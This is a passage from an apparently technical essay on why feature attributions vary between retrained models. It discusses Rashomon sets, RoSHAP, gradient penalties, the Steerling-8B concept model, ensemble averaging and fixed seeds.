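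For some model classes, the method covers the whole Rashomon set rather than a sample. An additive model's output is a sum of functions of single features. If the loss is squared error, the good models fill an ellipsoid in weight space. The attributions are linear in the weights, so a formula gives their highest and lowest values over the ellipsoid. Laberge and colleagues also have methods for kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

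They tested the additive version on the prices of 1,446 houses, counting a model as good if its error was at most $200 above the minimum. For the cheapest house, the good models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. The lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but it had the opposite effect in some other good models, so the feature dropped out. The researchers had removed strongly correlated features beforehand, so the test doesn't show how many orderings among such features would hold in all the good models.

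With neural networks, one can check agreement only among the networks one has trained, and a few are not enough. If 5% of runs reverse a pair, five runs will still all agree on the original order 77% of the time (0.95⁵), while sixty runs will do so only 5% of the time. Adding runs can only remove orderings, and a single poorly trained network can remove a useful one, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting the number of surviving statements against the tolerance and choosing a point where a slightly higher tolerance would change little.

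A partial order is useful to someone who wants claims that don't depend on which good model came out of training. It doesn't show how the deployed network ranks the pairs left out.

### Reporting the distribution

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, keep the whole distribution of a feature's scores. They repeatedly resample the training data, refit the model, and add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the rows left out. They then summarise each feature's totals as

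RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, m is the median of the other totals, and s is the standard deviation. A feature with m = 6 and s = 1 scores 36, while one with m = 10 and s = 5 scores 20. The steadier feature ranks higher even though it usually contributes less. A low score can therefore mean that a feature is weak or that it is unstable, and only the distribution shows which.

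In a simulation with 10 informative features among 1,000, RoSHAP placed eight of the 10 in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or 10. SHAP values from a single XGBoost model placed five of them in the top 12 and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. The study doesn't compare RoSHAP with a plain average over the same refits, so the gain may come from refitting rather than from RoSHAP's formula.

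Xiang and colleagues also prove that the totals approach a normal distribution as the number of rows grows, so a mean and standard deviation would be enough to describe them. The proof assumes that a feature's scores for different rows vary independently. But if a refitted model switches from one feature to another, the scores of all the rows change together, and the totals can form two separate peaks however many rows there are.

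The method tests which features would stay important if the data had been slightly different, not if the seed had changed. The tabular experiments kept the model seed fixed, and Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model to future work. Keeping the data fixed and changing the seed would give the corresponding distribution for run-to-run instability.

### Training smoother models

All these remedies summarise what training produces. Another approach is to change training so that fewer functions fit equally well. Srinivas argues that standard training leaves gradients largely arbitrary, and that requiring the model to be smooth makes them less arbitrary.

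The example with two equal features shows how this can work. A linear model's gradient consists of its weights, so penalising the squared gradient has the same effect as the earlier penalty on squared weights. If training converges, every seed ends with equal weights. A gradient penalty also discourages the rapid wave 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) from the earlier example, because adding it to the model with equal weights would raise the squared gradient on the data from 0.5 to 200.5.

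The same penalty sometimes does little to stabilize interventional Shapley values. For example, the unused unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) has zero gradient on all the data, so a gradient penalty at the data points does not change the unit's effect on the Shapley values.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) compares several ways of making image classifiers smoother, including penalising gradients, averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input, and training on images altered to cause mistakes. The resulting gradients looked more meaningful to people and were closer to those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. Srinivas and Bordt also found that models can be made too robust, which affects both their accuracy and their gradients.

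This is evidence that smoothness gives gradients more structure. The case that it also makes them agree between runs rests on argument rather than experiment. A direct test would be to train several networks at each penalty strength, changing only the seed, and compare both the attributions and the accuracy.

Even if the test succeeded, the penalty would only have selected one of many functions that fit the data equally well. The selection would be consistent, but it would depend on the penalty as well as the data, as in Bensmail's gene rankings. Attributions from a smoother model are more reproducible, but the features they rank highly aren't necessarily the ones that matter in the real world.

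### Fixing the form of the explanation

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the explanation into the model. Their model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and fixes three things before training:

- **A library of concepts.** It contains more than 33,000 topics and styles that people can recognise, with labels for the training text.
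- **A way to remove a word.** Training often replaces words with a mask, so the model learns what to predict when a word is missing.
- **A sum.** Each output logit is exactly the sum of the contributions of the concepts and a remainder.

Madsen and colleagues argue that this design addresses the instability of explanations, because different training runs would produce different weights but share the same library, mask and sum. They infer this from the design and don't support the argument with a comparison of retrained models. Such a comparison would be expensive, since the model was trained on more than a trillion tokens.

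Explanations of the same form can still have different scores across runs. Suppose the concepts "cooking" and "recipes" almost always occur together. One run could give them contributions of 1 and 0, and another 0 and 1, and both sums would be exact. The scores also explain single logits, so they can include the random component that all logits share.

Masking words during training could help more, because it trains the model on inputs with missing words. If two words carry the same information, every well-trained model should keep its prediction when only one of them is masked. Shapley values computed with masks would then be 1/2 for each word in every run. But Madsen and colleagues score a word by masking it alone, which would give both words a score of 0. These scores would be stable, but they would not show that the prediction depends on the pair.

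The design seems to reduce performance only modestly. The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters, and Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the design requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain one that is already in use.

### Whose explanation is the average?

The main objection to averaging is that it describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not the one network that makes the decisions. An average attribution of (1/2, 1/2) for two equal features can correctly summarize training and still be wrong about a deployed network that uses only x₁. Caraker and colleagues say that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, so an auditor still needs that network's own attribution. The average can then show whether that attribution is typical of networks trained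 the same way.

The objection disappears if the ensemble itself makes the decisions. Input gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the model, so with the same settings throughout,

attribution of (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n = average of the attributions of f₁, …, fₙ

In the example, the average model is (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its attribution is exactly (1/2, 1/2). An ensemble may also be more accurate. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks, and the average of the five had a lower test error (0.42) than any of them alone. But every prediction requires running all n networks.

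The identity holds only if the ensemble averages the same output that the attributions explain. It fails for the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, which return the winner of a vote. The number of votes for a label changes only when a network switches its prediction, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The averaged gradients therefore describe the individual networks rather than the vote.

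Training a single network to imitate the ensemble would reduce the computation needed for predictions, and Ley and colleagues suggest exploring this. But even if the new network matched the ensemble's outputs on the data, its attributions could differ, for the same reasons that attributions can differ between two ordinary networks.

### Fixing the seed

The easiest way to get the same attribution twice is to train with the same seed. If the software and hardware are deterministic, training then produces the same network every time. This helps anyone who needs to rebuild a deployed network or check a published result.

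Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary. In the linear model with two equal features, the same feature then ranks first every time, but nothing in the data favours it.

Fixing the seed avoids the conflict described by the impossibility theorem only by reducing the set of models to one. The variance over runs is then zero, so the SNR no longer measures how the explanation depends on the seed.

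Fixing the seed does not always keep attributions stable when the training data changes. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in which single training example was left out. The rank correlation between two networks' attributions for the same input averaged 0.91 on the census data but only 0.59 on German credit. A bank that retrains its network on new data can therefore get different reasons for the same decision, even if it keeps the old seed.
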